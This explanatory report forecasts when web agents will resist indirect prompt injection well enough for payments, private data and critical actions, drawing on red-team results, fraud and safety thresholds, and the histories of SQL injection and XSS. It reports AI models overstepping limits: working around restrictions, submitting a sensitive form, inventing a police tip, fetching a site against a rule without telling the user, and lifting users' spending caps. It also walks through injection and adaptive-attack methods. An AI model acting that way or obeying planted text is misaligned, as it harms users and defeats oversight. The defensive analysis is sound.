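# Forecasting when autonomous web agents will be secure enough for high-stakes use

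## Web agents, prompt injection and what is being forecast

A web agent is an AI system that reads web content and takes actions on a user's behalf, such as clicking, filling in forms, sending messages and paying. Examples include the agent mode of OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, and Anthropic's browser extension, Claude for Chrome. These agents are vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The agent can then leak a document or pay a stranger. Whether people can sensibly give agents access to bank accounts, health records or administrator passwords depends largely on how small the remaining risk becomes, and when.

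### From request to action

A web agent runs a language model in a loop with a browser. The user types a task, such as booking a hotel near a conference. Ordinary software around the model loads a page, converts it into a form the model can process, and adds it to the user's request and the developer's instructions. The model then produces the next step, such as clicking a link or typing text into a form field. The software carries out that step and sends the resulting page back to the model. The loop repeats until the model produces a final answer or the agent reaches a limit set by the developer.

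Some steps only gather information. Others are state-changing actions, which alter something outside the conversation, such as by making a payment, deleting data or sending a message. State-changing actions carry most of the risk, but gathering information can also do harm. Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, described a case from July 2026 in which Anthropic's Claude leaked a user's name, home city and employer just by opening links. The attacker's site offered a page for each letter, and the order in which Claude visited the pages spelled out the information. Anthropic has since fixed the vulnerability.

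Agents also differ in the form in which they receive a page. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of web pages for testing defences against injection, notes that some agents process filtered HTML and others a screenshot. A third form is the accessibility tree, the kind of structured page outline that screen readers use. Converting a page between forms can remove or alter planted text, so a page that hijacks one agent may be harmless to another.

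Whatever its form, the page reaches the model in the same stream as everything else. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how developers try to separate the parts of this stream by wrapping each in tags that mark it as system instructions, a user message, the model's own reasoning, or output from a tool such as the browser. Each role carries a level of authority. System instructions take priority over the user's, and the model should treat tool output as information, never as instructions. But the tags are also text in the stream, and no separate mechanism enforces them, so the model has to learn to respect them.

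Ye and colleagues measured how well models learn to use the tags that mark where text comes from. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to recognise from a model's internal activity which tag surrounded a neutral piece of text. They then gave the model text that sounded like a user's but was tagged as tool output. In one model, the probe assigned that text an 88% probability of being the user's and a 9% probability of being tool output. This confusion also predicted whether attacks would succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most. Probes need access to a model's internals, which outside researchers usually have only for models with downloadable weights, so this is indirect evidence about the leading commercial agents.

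### One injection, step by step

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection as a distinct kind of attack. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. The paper showed, on Microsoft's Bing Chat among other systems, that an attacker could instead place text where an application would later retrieve it.

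OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) demonstrates a complete prompt injection attack. An attacker sends the user an email that instructs an agent to write a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. This requires only an email address, not a password or access to the user's computer. The message sits in the inbox until the user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent then opens the inbox and reads the attacker's text along with the user's request. The model treats the text as authoritative and produces the steps for writing and sending the resignation letter. The browser carries them out, and the out-of-office reply is never written.

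The attack can fail at several points. The agent might never open that email, or a detector might flag it. The model might recognise the text as data and carry on with its task. The agent might not have permission to send mail. The user might also refuse when the agent asks for confirmation, which OpenAI designs its agents to do before some consequential actions. How often an attack causes harm therefore depends on the detectors, the agent's permissions and the user as well as the model.

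Attackers have begun to try prompt injection outside the laboratory. Among pages that a deployed browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026, Chen and colleagues found 58,036 that contained an instruction meant to divert an agent from its task. These made up 5.3% of the pages they examined, all of which automatic filters had already flagged as suspicious, so the figure does not estimate how much of the web is hostile. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text intended to make agents send cryptocurrency payments.

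### Attack, error and overreach

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, as Willison (2024) complained. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get past the safety rules that developers build into a model, whereas an indirect prompt injection is an attack on the user. Willison's definition of prompt injection, which *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, depends on whether an application has joined trusted text to untrusted text. Ye and colleagues also count a jailbreak as prompt injection if the user's message imitates a more privileged role. This disagreement matters little for forecasting the security of web agents, where the attacker is an outsider who controls some of the content the agent reads.

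Agents also make ordinary mistakes, such as buying the wrong size or misreading a date, when nobody is attacking them. A test that counts every bad outcome as a successful attack will overstate the security problem, so it needs control runs without the attack. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) tested two shopping agents, each running on two different models, with 180 runs under attack for each pairing of agent and model and another 180 with the attack removed. One measure of failure was 16 to 27 percentage points higher under attack, and the other was 1 to 15 points higher. Most of the failures on the first measure therefore came from the attacks, while the second measure barely changed for some pairings.

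An agent can also exceed its authority with no attacker present. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around restrictions to reach data, and one type of case in which it submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the incidents included an invented tip to the police. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on safety tests published with the model, describes a milder case in which the model used a command-line tool to fetch a website despite an explicit rule against it, and did not tell the user.

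Whether a loss was caused by an attack or by an agent's own overreach matters a great deal for forecasting, even if it matters little to the user whose account was emptied. Developers can observe how often agents err or overreach in normal use and, with care, extrapolate those rates to further normal use. The rate of successful attacks, however, depends on people who choose their targets and change their methods when a defence stops them. Willison also treats accidental damage and prompt injection as separate problems, and worries more about injection.

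Some attacks are hard to classify as prompt injection. In August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to run hostile code by preparing the files it would work with. A reader pointed out to Willison that the model had never followed a planted instruction, and Willison agreed that the attack was not a classic prompt injection. A forecast of harm from attackers should still count such cases, because an outsider supplied the material and the user would bear the loss.

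### How tests measure attacks

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose, with permission, to find out how it fails. The basic unit of such a test is the scenario. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a report on a public attack competition, each scenario consists of a harmless user task, a place where the attacker can insert text, a harmful action the attacker wants, and criteria for success. An attempt is one try at one scenario. Testers use "attack success rate" (ASR) to mean either the fraction of all attempts that succeed or the fraction of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. ASR@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts on the same scenario succeeds.

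Anthropic's browser test of Claude Opus 5 shows how far attempt-level ASR and ASR@k can differ. Professional red-teamers supplied the attacks, and each of 129 scenarios received 10 attempts, for 1,290 in total. With the model's extended reasoning switched on and the safeguards around it switched off, 3.70% of attempts succeeded, or about 48. These successes fell in only 11 scenarios, so the scenario-level ASR, which is also the test's estimate of ASR@10, was 8.5%. If every attempt had carried the same independent 3.7% chance, we would expect at least one success in about 31% of scenarios (1 − 0.963¹⁰). The actual figure was lower because the successes were concentrated in a few scenarios, so ASR@k cannot be calculated from the attempt-level rate alone.

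A static test replays a fixed set of attacks, while an adaptive attack changes in response to the target's behaviour. Chen and colleagues built a program that adapts attacks automatically. It plants text in a page, runs the agent in a closed environment, and checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved. After a failure, one model analyses what went wrong, another rewrites the text, and the program tries again from the same starting point. Injections that succeeded on a few percent of tasks when replayed unchanged reached success rates of up to 95.41% after revision, and 78.79% on average across the target agents. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) had already shown that resistance to fixed attack texts does not imply resistance to an attacker who revises them.

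An adaptive test can overstate the risk from real attackers. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually do not know the exact system they face, and that each further attempt raises the chance of detection. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, participants could see the conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. The researchers therefore treat their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn, not as a measure of how often attacks happen.

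### The event to forecast

The quantity that matters for deployment is residual risk: the expected harm that remains after all defences, for a stated use, volume of tasks and attacker. The event to forecast is the first date on which this risk falls below a named threshold and stays there. In symbols, if R(s) is the residual risk at date s and τ is the threshold, the date is

T = the earliest t such that R(s) < τ for every s ≥ t.

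For example, a forecast could estimate the first date on which a publicly available agent can pay a small company's invoices from the company's inbox with an expected annual loss below a fixed sum. It would assume that criminals can send the agent email but cannot watch it work.

The definition has to name the use because security in one setting may not carry over to another. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) reports no successes in 140 attacks on two leading models during browser tasks, but attacks on the same models working as coding agents succeeded up to 100% of the time. The definition also has to name the attacker because attackers vary widely in effort and skill. In a public challenge, 6,000 attempts failed to extract a secret from one email assistant. Willison still advised against using such systems where an injection could do irreversible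 damage, because a more sophisticated attack might succeed.

The words "stays there" are needed because security can later get worse. In Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, Claude Opus 5 was hijacked in 3.70% of attempts, compared with 0.93% for the older Claude Sonnet 5. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no attack succeeded against either model, so a newer model that is easier to hijack does not necessarily make the whole system riskier. But it can, and attackers also improve. Nobody can observe every later date, so a forecasting question that can be settled in practice has to replace "stays there" with a fixed period, perhaps a year.

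Forecasting when web agents will be secure enough for high-stakes use is different from forecasting when prompt injection will be solved. "Solved" suggests that no planted text could ever hijack an agent, and that may never happen. OpenAI considers a full solution unlikely, and *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says the flaw may never be fully fixed. Both still expect that developers can reduce the risk. An agent that falls for some attacks may be safe enough for a job in which it cannot send money or data anywhere that matters. If a job has enough volume and high enough losses, even resisting nearly every attack may not be enough. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 with new safeguards for its browser extension, it wrote that even a 1% attack success rate was a meaningful risk.

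A forecast of T starts from the security threshold, because the same agent can meet it for one use and miss it for another. Past cases of comparable software flaws form a reference class, which gives a base rate for how long such problems last. Red-team results show how well current agents resist attacks, but turning them into residual risk also takes estimates of how often an agent meets hostile content, how many tasks it performs and how much harm a successful attack does. Defences outside the model can lower that risk, so the estimate also has to account for their likely adoption. The forecaster then combines all of this into a probability for each possible date. Written resolution criteria determine whether the event has happened. Forecasts can then be compared with the outcome using a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they really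 believe.

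## What would count as secure enough

A web agent is secure enough for a job when the residual risk is below what the people exposed to it would accept. Banks, safety regulators and aviation authorities have long had to decide how much risk to accept. Their limits differ by several orders of magnitude, mainly because the harms do, so a threshold for agents has to start from how much harm a hijacked task is likely to cause.

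### Expected loss per task

The expected loss from attacks on a single task is the product of four factors:

expected loss per task = P(task meets hostile content) × P(attack succeeds) × P(harm is not caught or reversed) × size of loss

Each probability assumes that the event before it has happened. The second factor, for example, is the chance that an attack succeeds once the agent has read it. Red-team results are the main evidence for this factor. The size of the loss is averaged over the harms that go through, not over all users, because attackers prefer accounts that hold something valuable.

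Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent performs 10 million tasks a day, 1 task in 10,000 is attacked, and 0.2% of those attacks succeed. Then 1,000 tasks a day are attacked, and two are hijacked. If users or banks reverse half of the hijacks and each of the others costs $1,000, the expected loss is $1,000 a day, or a hundredth of a cent per task.

Few people would give up a useful service over a hundredth of a cent, but the risk adds up over a year. If someone gives this agent ten tasks a day, and an attacker has a two in ten million chance of hijacking each one, the probability of at least one hijack in the year's 3,650 tasks is about 1 in 1,400. Among a million such users, attackers would hijack about 730 tasks a year.

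Halving any one factor halves the expected loss, so halving the amount of hostile content an agent encounters helps as much as halving the chance that such content fools the model. But the factors affect each other. An agent with access to more money is a better target, so larger potential losses will probably attract more attacks. Forecasters therefore can't assume that today's exposure, measured while most agents handle small sums, will stay the same when agents pay invoices.

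### When many users meet the same attack

An average of two hijacks a day can mean zero to five hijacks on nearly every day, or 1,000 hijacks on one day in 500 and none on the others. The first pattern occurs if the 1,000 daily attacks all use different texts, each with an independent 0.2% chance of success. The second occurs if all 1,000 attacks on a given day come from a single payload, meaning one planted text, that an attacker has posted on a popular site, and one payload in 500 works on every copy of the agent while the others never work.

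In the second situation, the developer has a 48% chance of seeing no hijacks in the first year, and could easily conclude that the agent is safe. Recovery may also be harder, because a bank that can reverse two payments a day may not be able to reverse 1,000 before the thief has moved the money.

Real attacks presumably fall between these extremes. Users of the same agent usually run the same model, so a text that hijacks one copy is likely to hijack others that read it in similar circumstances. Some attacks also work on different models. Dziemian and colleagues studied this transfer in their public competition and identified templates that attackers could reuse widely. They caution that transfer may look more common than it is, because participants could see what had worked on one model and adapt it for the next.

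A threshold therefore needs one limit on the average loss and another on how often a single payload may harm many people at once.

### Limits in other fields

Payment fraud is the closest comparison, because it also involves attackers who change their methods. The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* puts fraud at 0.033% of the value of card payments in 2024, or 33 cents in every €1,000. For credit transfers, which move money directly between bank accounts, the rate was 0.001%. Banks and their customers tolerate these rates, but nobody chose them in advance as limits. A low rate can also accompany a large total. Fraudulent credit transfers came to €2.5 billion, almost twice the €1.3 billion for cards.

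The card rate is a lenient standard for an agent that rarely encounters attacks. If 1 task in 10,000 involves an attack, an agent that fell for every one would lose only 0.01% of the money it spends, provided that each attack cost no more than an average purchase. If each successful attack instead took a hundred times the average purchase, and nobody recovered any of it, the agent could fall for at most 3.3% of attacks and still meet the card standard. The attack success rate that meets the standard therefore depends heavily on how much an attacker can take per attack.

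For physical danger, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) gives guideline figures in *Reducing risks, protecting people*. It treats a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 as the most that workers should normally bear, 1 in 10,000 as the most that anyone should impose on a member of the public, and 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. HSE says the upper limits rarely matter in practice because most industries do much better. In construction, for example, the death rate in 1999/2000 was about 1 in 21,000.

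HSE also has a second limit, of a kind that agents need too. It considers an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site intolerable if the estimated frequency is above once in 5,000 years. The limits still do not cover everything that people object to. In the late 1990s the average risk of death from gas in Great Britain was about 1 in 1.5 million a year, below the broadly acceptable level, but the public was still concerned because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks. HSE responded with enforcement. People may well react similarly to hijacked agents, especially if a developer has saved money on safeguards.

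Aviation has the strictest figure. According to *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on aircraft systems, a catastrophic failure should have an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. A catastrophic failure is one that causes multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The limit is about 1 in 10 million for less severe "hazardous" failures and about 1 in 100,000 for still less severe "major" ones.

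The FAA also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. Several failures count as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. This rule is demanding when applied to web agents. Developers often put a detector in front of the model, but if the same text can fool both, they amount to a single point of failure.

Both agencies wrote these limits for accidents, and the FAA's guidance explicitly excludes sabotage from the external events it covers. An aircraft part that failed once in ten million hours last year will probably fail at about the same rate next year, but an agent's failure rate can rise suddenly if someone finds a payload that works. Meeting an aviation-style limit once is therefore weaker evidence of safety for an agent than for an aircraft.

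### A human assistant as the standard

Human assistants already do much of the work that people want to give to agents, and attackers fool them too. One could therefore call an agent secure enough once it is no easier to fool than the person who would otherwise do the job. This standard doesn't require perfection, which employers have never expected of their staff, and researchers have measured how people perform against such attacks.

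Hospitals give employees access to medical records even though many of them click on phishing links. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed simulated phishing emails sent to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months. The median click rate was 10%, but rates ranged from 1–2% for dull emails to over 30% for the most effective. More than 56% of employees clicked at least once during the study. Training employees after they clicked lowered the average click rate by only 2%.

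OpenAI makes a related argument in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026). It says the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, in which someone talks a person into doing the wrong thing. It compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to deceive the worker, so ordinary software limits how much the worker can refund. OpenAI recommends giving an agent the same controls that a human in its position should have. The Decoder reported in December 2025 that the company's goal is for users to trust an agent as they would a "highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend".

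The 10% click rate for hospital staff and the 3.70% of attempts that succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's browser test without safeguards don't show that the agent already does better than people, because they measure different things. Clicking a phishing link is an early step, after which the attacker may still fail to steal anything, whereas a successful attempt in the browser test meant that the agent had been hijacked. The attackers also differed. The hospital sent prepared emails to thousands of people, while professional red-teamers supplied the attacks on Claude.

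The more serious objection is that copies of an agent share the same weaknesses, whereas people fail independently of one another. If every employee had an independent 10% chance of clicking each month, about 57% would click at least once in eight months, which is close to what Ho and colleagues observed. The match is rough because some emails were far more persuasive than others, but it fits their finding that avoiding one email was a poor predictor of how someone would handle the next. In Anthropic's test, by contrast, successful attacks clustered in a few scenarios. An attacker who finds one of those weak spots can quickly use it against every customer with the same agent.

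The Decoder called OpenAI's comparison misleading because phishing exploits human weaknesses such as inattention, while prompt injection exploits a technical flaw. Willison pointed out that he would lend a trusted friend his logged-in browser only because the friend would face social consequences for abusing that trust, while an AI system cannot be held accountable like that. But uniformity also helps defenders, because a developer who fixes a weakness can fix it in every copy. Ho and colleagues found that training people barely helped.

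Willison would set a much stricter standard than human performance. He has written that a filter that catches 99% of attacks is "effectively worthless" in security, because attackers look for the remaining 1% and need only one success to steal private data. He is right when an attacker can keep trying and a single success is a disaster. His argument is less convincing for the refund worker, whose employer can survive occasional fraud because each loss is small. So the human standard is reasonable for jobs in which ordinary software limits the damage from each mistake, but it doesn't settle how much risk of a mass attack to accept.

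### Attacks in the wild

The first factor in the formula, how often a task meets hostile content, has the least direct evidence. In April 2026 Google published an analysis of planted instructions on the public web. Google searched Common Crawl, an archive of monthly snapshots that each cover two to three billion pages, for phrases common in prompt injections. It then used its Gemini model to classify whether the text was out of place on its page, and people checked the results. These steps were necessary because most of the initial matches were harmless, such as security articles that quoted an injection as an example.

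Much of what remained was not criminal. Some site owners planted jokes, such as instructions to change the agent's tone. Others wanted AI systems to recommend their business or stay away from their site. One page lured agents to a second page that never finished loading. Google found a small number of injections meant to steal data and several with instructions to delete the files on the user's machine. It judged these attacks unsophisticated and saw few signs that criminals were using the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

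The number of malicious injections that Google detected rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace, the number would triple in a year, though three months is a short period to project from. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents are now more valuable targets and attackers can use AI to automate their work. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint published its own evidence of real attacks the same week as Google.

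None of this gives the probability that an agent will encounter an attack during a task. Google reported the growth in malicious pages but not their number. The archive leaves out most social media and anything behind a login, including email, where an agent that pays invoices would encounter many of its attackers. Each page also counts only once, however often agents visit it. The hostile pages that Chen and colleagues collected from a deployed agent's browsing are closer to what agents read, but they don't give a rate either. A company could get a better estimate by checking a random sample of the pages and messages its agent reads.

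There is even less evidence of actual losses. Google's scan could not show whether any agent had obeyed a planted instruction, and the same is true of the hidden requests for cryptocurrency that Zscaler found. OpenAI says that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT try to send private information to an outsider, and that most fail because the model refuses. Official fraud statistics can't yet provide the missing evidence, since the European figures end in 2024, before ChatGPT Atlas existed.

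The reports from banks are harder to interpret. Bonk (2026) wrote in *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* that sources at several banks had seen agents act independently of their users' instructions. The cause could be hijacking, ordinary mistakes or overreach. Until banks record the cause, a forecaster should neither count such cases as attacks nor treat the lack of confirmed thefts as evidence that attacks are rare.

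### What vendors, banks and regulators accept

Vendors sell agents before prompt injection is solved. Two months after launching agent mode in ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI acknowledged that it "expands the security threat surface" (Fortune, 2025). Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says that prompt injection is not a problem that can be solved once and then left alone. Both companies therefore accept some level of risk.

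It is harder to say how far above, because part of the protection depends on the user. OpenAI advises people to keep the agent logged out of their accounts when possible, give it specific instructions and check its confirmation requests carefully. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), an industry body's brief, also recommends confirmation before high-stakes or irreversible actions, but warns that some users may click through these requests without reading them, which would create only an illusion of oversight. Vendors are therefore relying on users to lower the formula's third factor, the chance that nobody catches the harm, and it isn't safe to assume that users do this reliably.

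Consumers are nonetheless giving agents access because, according to CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* (2026), more access makes an agent more capable. Some consumers set spending caps. But in tests by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale, nine of ten frontier models bypassed users' policies to lift these caps (PYMNTS, *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds*, 2026). No customer lost money in the tests, but the results suggest that a cap should count towards the threshold only if the agent cannot change it.

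CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) reports that banks have detected personal agents inside customers' accounts and are unhappy about it. An agent's presence in an account therefore shows that its user accepts the risk or hasn't thought about it, but it is little evidence that the bank accepts the risk.

Who bears the losses also matters, since a vendor could find a product's risk acceptable largely because other people carry it. In Europe in 2024, customers bore 38% of the losses from card fraud but about 85% of the losses from fraudulent credit transfers, according to the EBA and ECB. More than half of the transfer fraud by value involved a thief manipulating the payer, which is the nearest human equivalent to hijacking an agent. If agent losses are split the way transfer losses are, a product launch is weak evidence that the risk is low.

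Regulators already accept some payment risk in exchange for convenience. European rules require strong customer authentication, a second check on the payer's identity such as a code on their phone, for many electronic payments. They also allow exceptions, including for contactless payments, and only 40% of electronic card payments in 2024 used it. These rules imply that regulators tolerate small, frequent losses, but not that they would let an agent empty a business account without a person's approval.

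An insurance policy would be better evidence than a product launch or a rule for human payments, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates the risk. The premium would indicate the insurer's estimate of the average loss. Any cap on total payouts from a single attack would show how seriously the insurer takes the possibility that one payload hits thousands of customers.

### Three tiers of stakes

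The table divides the uses of web agents into three tiers and gives each a provisional limit. These are based on limits used in other fields, but adapting them to agents takes judgement, and forecasters can substitute their own numbers.

| Tier | Examples | Provisional threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible purchases | Buying goods by card; booking a refundable room | Attacks cost less than 0.03% of the value spent |
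| Private data | Reading email, health records or company files | Each user's yearly risk of a leak is below 1 in 1,000, and the yearly risk that one payload exposes 1,000 or more users is below 1 in 100 |
| Irreversible or critical actions | Transfers to new payees; deleting records; administrator access | No single successful injection can cause the harm, and the remaining risk is below 1 in 10 million per task |

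The limit for purchases is roughly the European rate of card fraud. That rate suits purchases because banks and sellers can usually refund the money and already have procedures for doing so.

Nobody can take back a leaked medical record, so defences for private data are useful only if they work before the information leaves. The limit for each user is ten times looser than HSE's limit on the risk of death that anyone may impose on the public, because a leak is much less bad than a death. The second limit follows HSE's approach to accidents with many victims, but uses a number chosen for leaks.

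For irreversible or critical actions, the rule about single injections and the figure of 1 in 10 million both come from the FAA. The figure is the FAA's limit for hazardous failures, applied per task instead of per flight hour. If lives depend on the action, 1 in a billion would be a closer match. Testing alone can hardly demonstrate failure rates this low, so much of the evidence has to come from limits that ordinary software places on the agent.

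An agent's tier depends on what it can do, not on what its user asks for. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a failure can do more damage the more permissions a user has granted. An agent buying socks while logged in to its user's email belongs in the private-data tier. If it can also send bank transfers to strangers, it belongs in the critical-actions tier.

The invented agent from earlier, which is hijacked twice a day, would fare differently in each tier. If its average purchase is $50, it spends $500 million a day and loses $1,000 of it, or 0.0002%, which is far below the limit for purchases. If it had access to private data, it would narrowly pass the limit on each user's risk, at about 1 in 1,400 a year. But if the hijacks came from shared payloads, 1,000 users would lose their data at once about every 500 days, and the agent would fail the limit on mass leaks. It would fail for critical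 actions either way, because two hijacks in 10 million tasks is twice the limit and each hijack needs only one successful injection.

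## How SQL injection, cross-site scripting and memory errors were brought under control

Web agents are too new to have a record that shows how long they will take to meet limits like these, but SQL injection, cross-site scripting and memory errors have much longer records. Each of these flaws lets an outsider use data to take control of a program that should only have processed it, much as an attacker takes control of an agent by planting an instruction. However, David C warns in a post for the National Cyber Security Centre against taking the comparison too far.

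For each flaw, the useful dates are when someone first described it publicly, when a reliable fix existed, when common tools applied that fix by default, and when the flaw measurably declined. These dates are far apart. Attackers still exploit all three flaws, and "under control" describes certain companies and products better than the software industry as a whole.

### SQL injection

Many websites keep their data in a database and send it commands in a language called SQL. SQL injection becomes possible when a site builds a command by pasting in text from a visitor. Suppose a site finds the owner of a phone number with this command, in which the number comes from a web form:

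`SELECT * FROM phonetable WHERE phone=5551212`

A visitor can type `5551212 SELECT * FROM table1` into the form instead. Some databases then run two commands, and the second fetches a table the visitor should never see. The database receives a single string, and nothing in it marks which part the programmer wrote.

This example follows one by rain.forest.puppy (1998) in *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities*, one of the earliest public descriptions of the flaw. The article, dated 25 December 1998, appeared in the hacker magazine *Phrack* and used Microsoft's database software for its examples. A colleague of the pseudonymous author had reported the flaw to Microsoft, which, according to the article, replied that it was not a problem.

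An obvious defence is to clean up the visitor's text. Words in SQL go inside quotation marks, so an attacker filling in a name has to type a quotation mark to break out of them. One of Microsoft's tools for building web pages already neutralised such marks by doubling them. But numbers in SQL don't need quotation marks, so the phone-number attack still worked. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI were still warning against this kind of defence 25 years later, calling it brittle and hard to enforce at scale in *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024).

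The reliable fix is the parameterised query, which keeps the command and the visitor's text apart. The program first sends the command with a placeholder:

`SELECT * FROM phonetable WHERE phone=?`

The database determines the structure of this command before it processes the visitor's text, which arrives separately as a value, so the text cannot add a second command. If the visitor tries the attack above, the database either reports that the text is not a number or searches for a phone number matching the whole string and finds none.

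This fix is older than the 1998 *Phrack* article, which described the flaw and recommended passing visitors' input as parameters. Microsoft's *SQLBindParameter Function* documents a command for attaching values to placeholders. The command came with version 2.0 of ODBC, a standard connection between programs and databases, and replaced a similar one in version 1.0, which dates from 1992.

Placeholders can stand for values but not for table names. The *Phrack* article described a sample page, supplied with Microsoft's web server, that let the visitor choose a table's name. Programmers have to check such names against a list of permitted names.

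The fix was known before it was easy to use everywhere. MySQL, a free database that many websites used, added parameterised queries only in 2004. Django, a popular toolkit for building websites, generated them automatically from its release in 2005, so programmers who used it normally were protected. PHP, the language behind much of the web, kept an older set of MySQL functions without parameter support until December 2015. For 17 years after the *Phrack* article, a beginner could therefore follow an old tutorial and write a vulnerable site with functions that came with PHP.

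In 2023, an SQL injection flaw led to one of the largest data thefts on record. The flaw was in MOVEit Transfer, a program that organisations use to exchange files, often sensitive ones. According to CISA and FBI's *#StopRansomware* (2023), the criminal group CL0P began exploiting the flaw, then unknown, on 27 May 2023. The group used it to install a hidden program on the servers, and copied the data through that program.

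The maker of MOVEit released a patch on 31 May, four days after the attacks began and too late for many customers. *Unpacking the MOVEit Breach*, a tally by the security company Emsisoft, had reached 2,773 organisations and 95.8 million people by June 2024, with some people probably counted more than once. Emsisoft also multiplied the number of people by an average cost of $165 per stolen record to get $15.8 billion, which illustrates the possible scale of the losses but does not measure them. The private-data threshold for agents includes a limit on mass leaks like this one.

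CISA and the FBI announced a joint alert on 25 March 2024 in response to that campaign (CISA, 2024). The agencies note that others had called SQL injection an "unforgivable" vulnerability since at least 2007. They ask senior executives to order formal reviews of their companies' code, and recommend libraries that make the safe method the default, along with automatic checks whenever a programmer submits a change. They were still asking companies to adopt a remedy that the *Phrack* article had included 25 years earlier.

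### Cross-site scripting

Cross-site scripting, or XSS, plants a program in a page that somebody else's browser will display. Suppose a site repeats each visitor's search on the results page:

`<p>You searched for: hotels</p>`

An attacker makes a link to this page that replaces "hotels" with `<script>malicious code</script>`, and persuades someone to click it. The site copies the text into the page, and the browser runs it as if it were the site's own code. The script can read whatever the page contains and act in the victim's account.

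The CERT Coordination Center, a US team that tracks internet security problems, published an advisory on the flaw on 2 February 2000. The next day Shockro (2000), in *Fwd*, forwarded it to Bugtraq, a mailing list for security researchers, and asked whether the flaw was seriously harmful. The question was understandable, since CERT had received no reports of attacks, but the advisory listed several serious possibilities, such as stealing the contents of a page or reaching servers inside a company's private network.

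By 2000, discussion sites had long stopped people from posting scripts for other members to read. Fewer developers had considered that a visitor might unknowingly send a malicious script to a site by clicking on a link. CERT used the name "cross-site" because one site's code ends up inside another site's page. Press reports caused some confusion, and two days after CERT's advisory, Hollebeek (2000) posted a correction in *recent 'cross site scripting' CERT advisory*. One misconception was that the problem was a single bug that a single patch might fix.

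The basic fix is to encode text before putting it on a page. The site replaces `<` with `&lt;`, so the browser displays the character instead of treating it as the start of a tag. The advisory that Shockro forwarded told developers to do this, and warned that removing dangerous characters from input would leave some risks. CERT/CC's *Understanding Malicious Content Mitigation for Web Developers*, which accompanied the advisory, gave more specific steps. As with SQL injection, a remedy was available by the time most developers heard of the problem.

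But encoding was much harder to apply consistently than parameterised queries. A large site puts outside text on its pages in thousands of places, and an attacker needs only one omission. The correct encoding also depends on where the text goes. Text that is harmless in a paragraph can run as a program if the site uses it as a link address, because browsers treat addresses that begin with `javascript:` as code.

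Filters that looked for bad text worked no better against cross-site scripting than they had against SQL injection. In October 2005 Samy Kamkar added a script to his profile on MySpace, then a leading social network. The script copied itself to the profile of anyone who viewed a page containing it. MySpace blocked the word "javascript", so he split it across two lines, which some browsers still read as one word. Within about a day the script had spread to more than a million profiles.

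Toolkits eventually took over this job from individual programmers through automatic escaping, which encodes all outside text unless the programmer explicitly asks for an exception. Django did this by default from version 1.0 in 2008, and Ruby on Rails from version 3.0 in 2010. React, which Facebook released in 2013 for building interactive pages, did so from the start. These defaults removed the most common mistake, but they did not protect older sites, and many early versions handled outside text correctly in paragraphs but not in links or scripts.

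Browser makers added a second safeguard, the content security policy (CSP), in which a site lists the scripts that may run on a page. The browser should then block an injected script even if the site forgot to encode it. Firefox introduced CSP in 2011. Most sites wrote policies that attackers could bypass, for instance by trusting any script from a domain that also hosted exploitable code. Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues found in *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (2016) that over 99% of the sites with a policy gained no protection from XSS. They recommended marking each legitimate script with an unguessable random number that changes every time the page loads.

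Some XSS never passes through the site's server, because a script already on the page takes text from the address bar and writes it into the page. Trusted Types, which Google's Chrome browser introduced in 2020, deals with this case. Once a site switches it on, the browser functions that turn text into page content no longer accept ordinary text, only special objects that a few pieces of developer-approved code can make.

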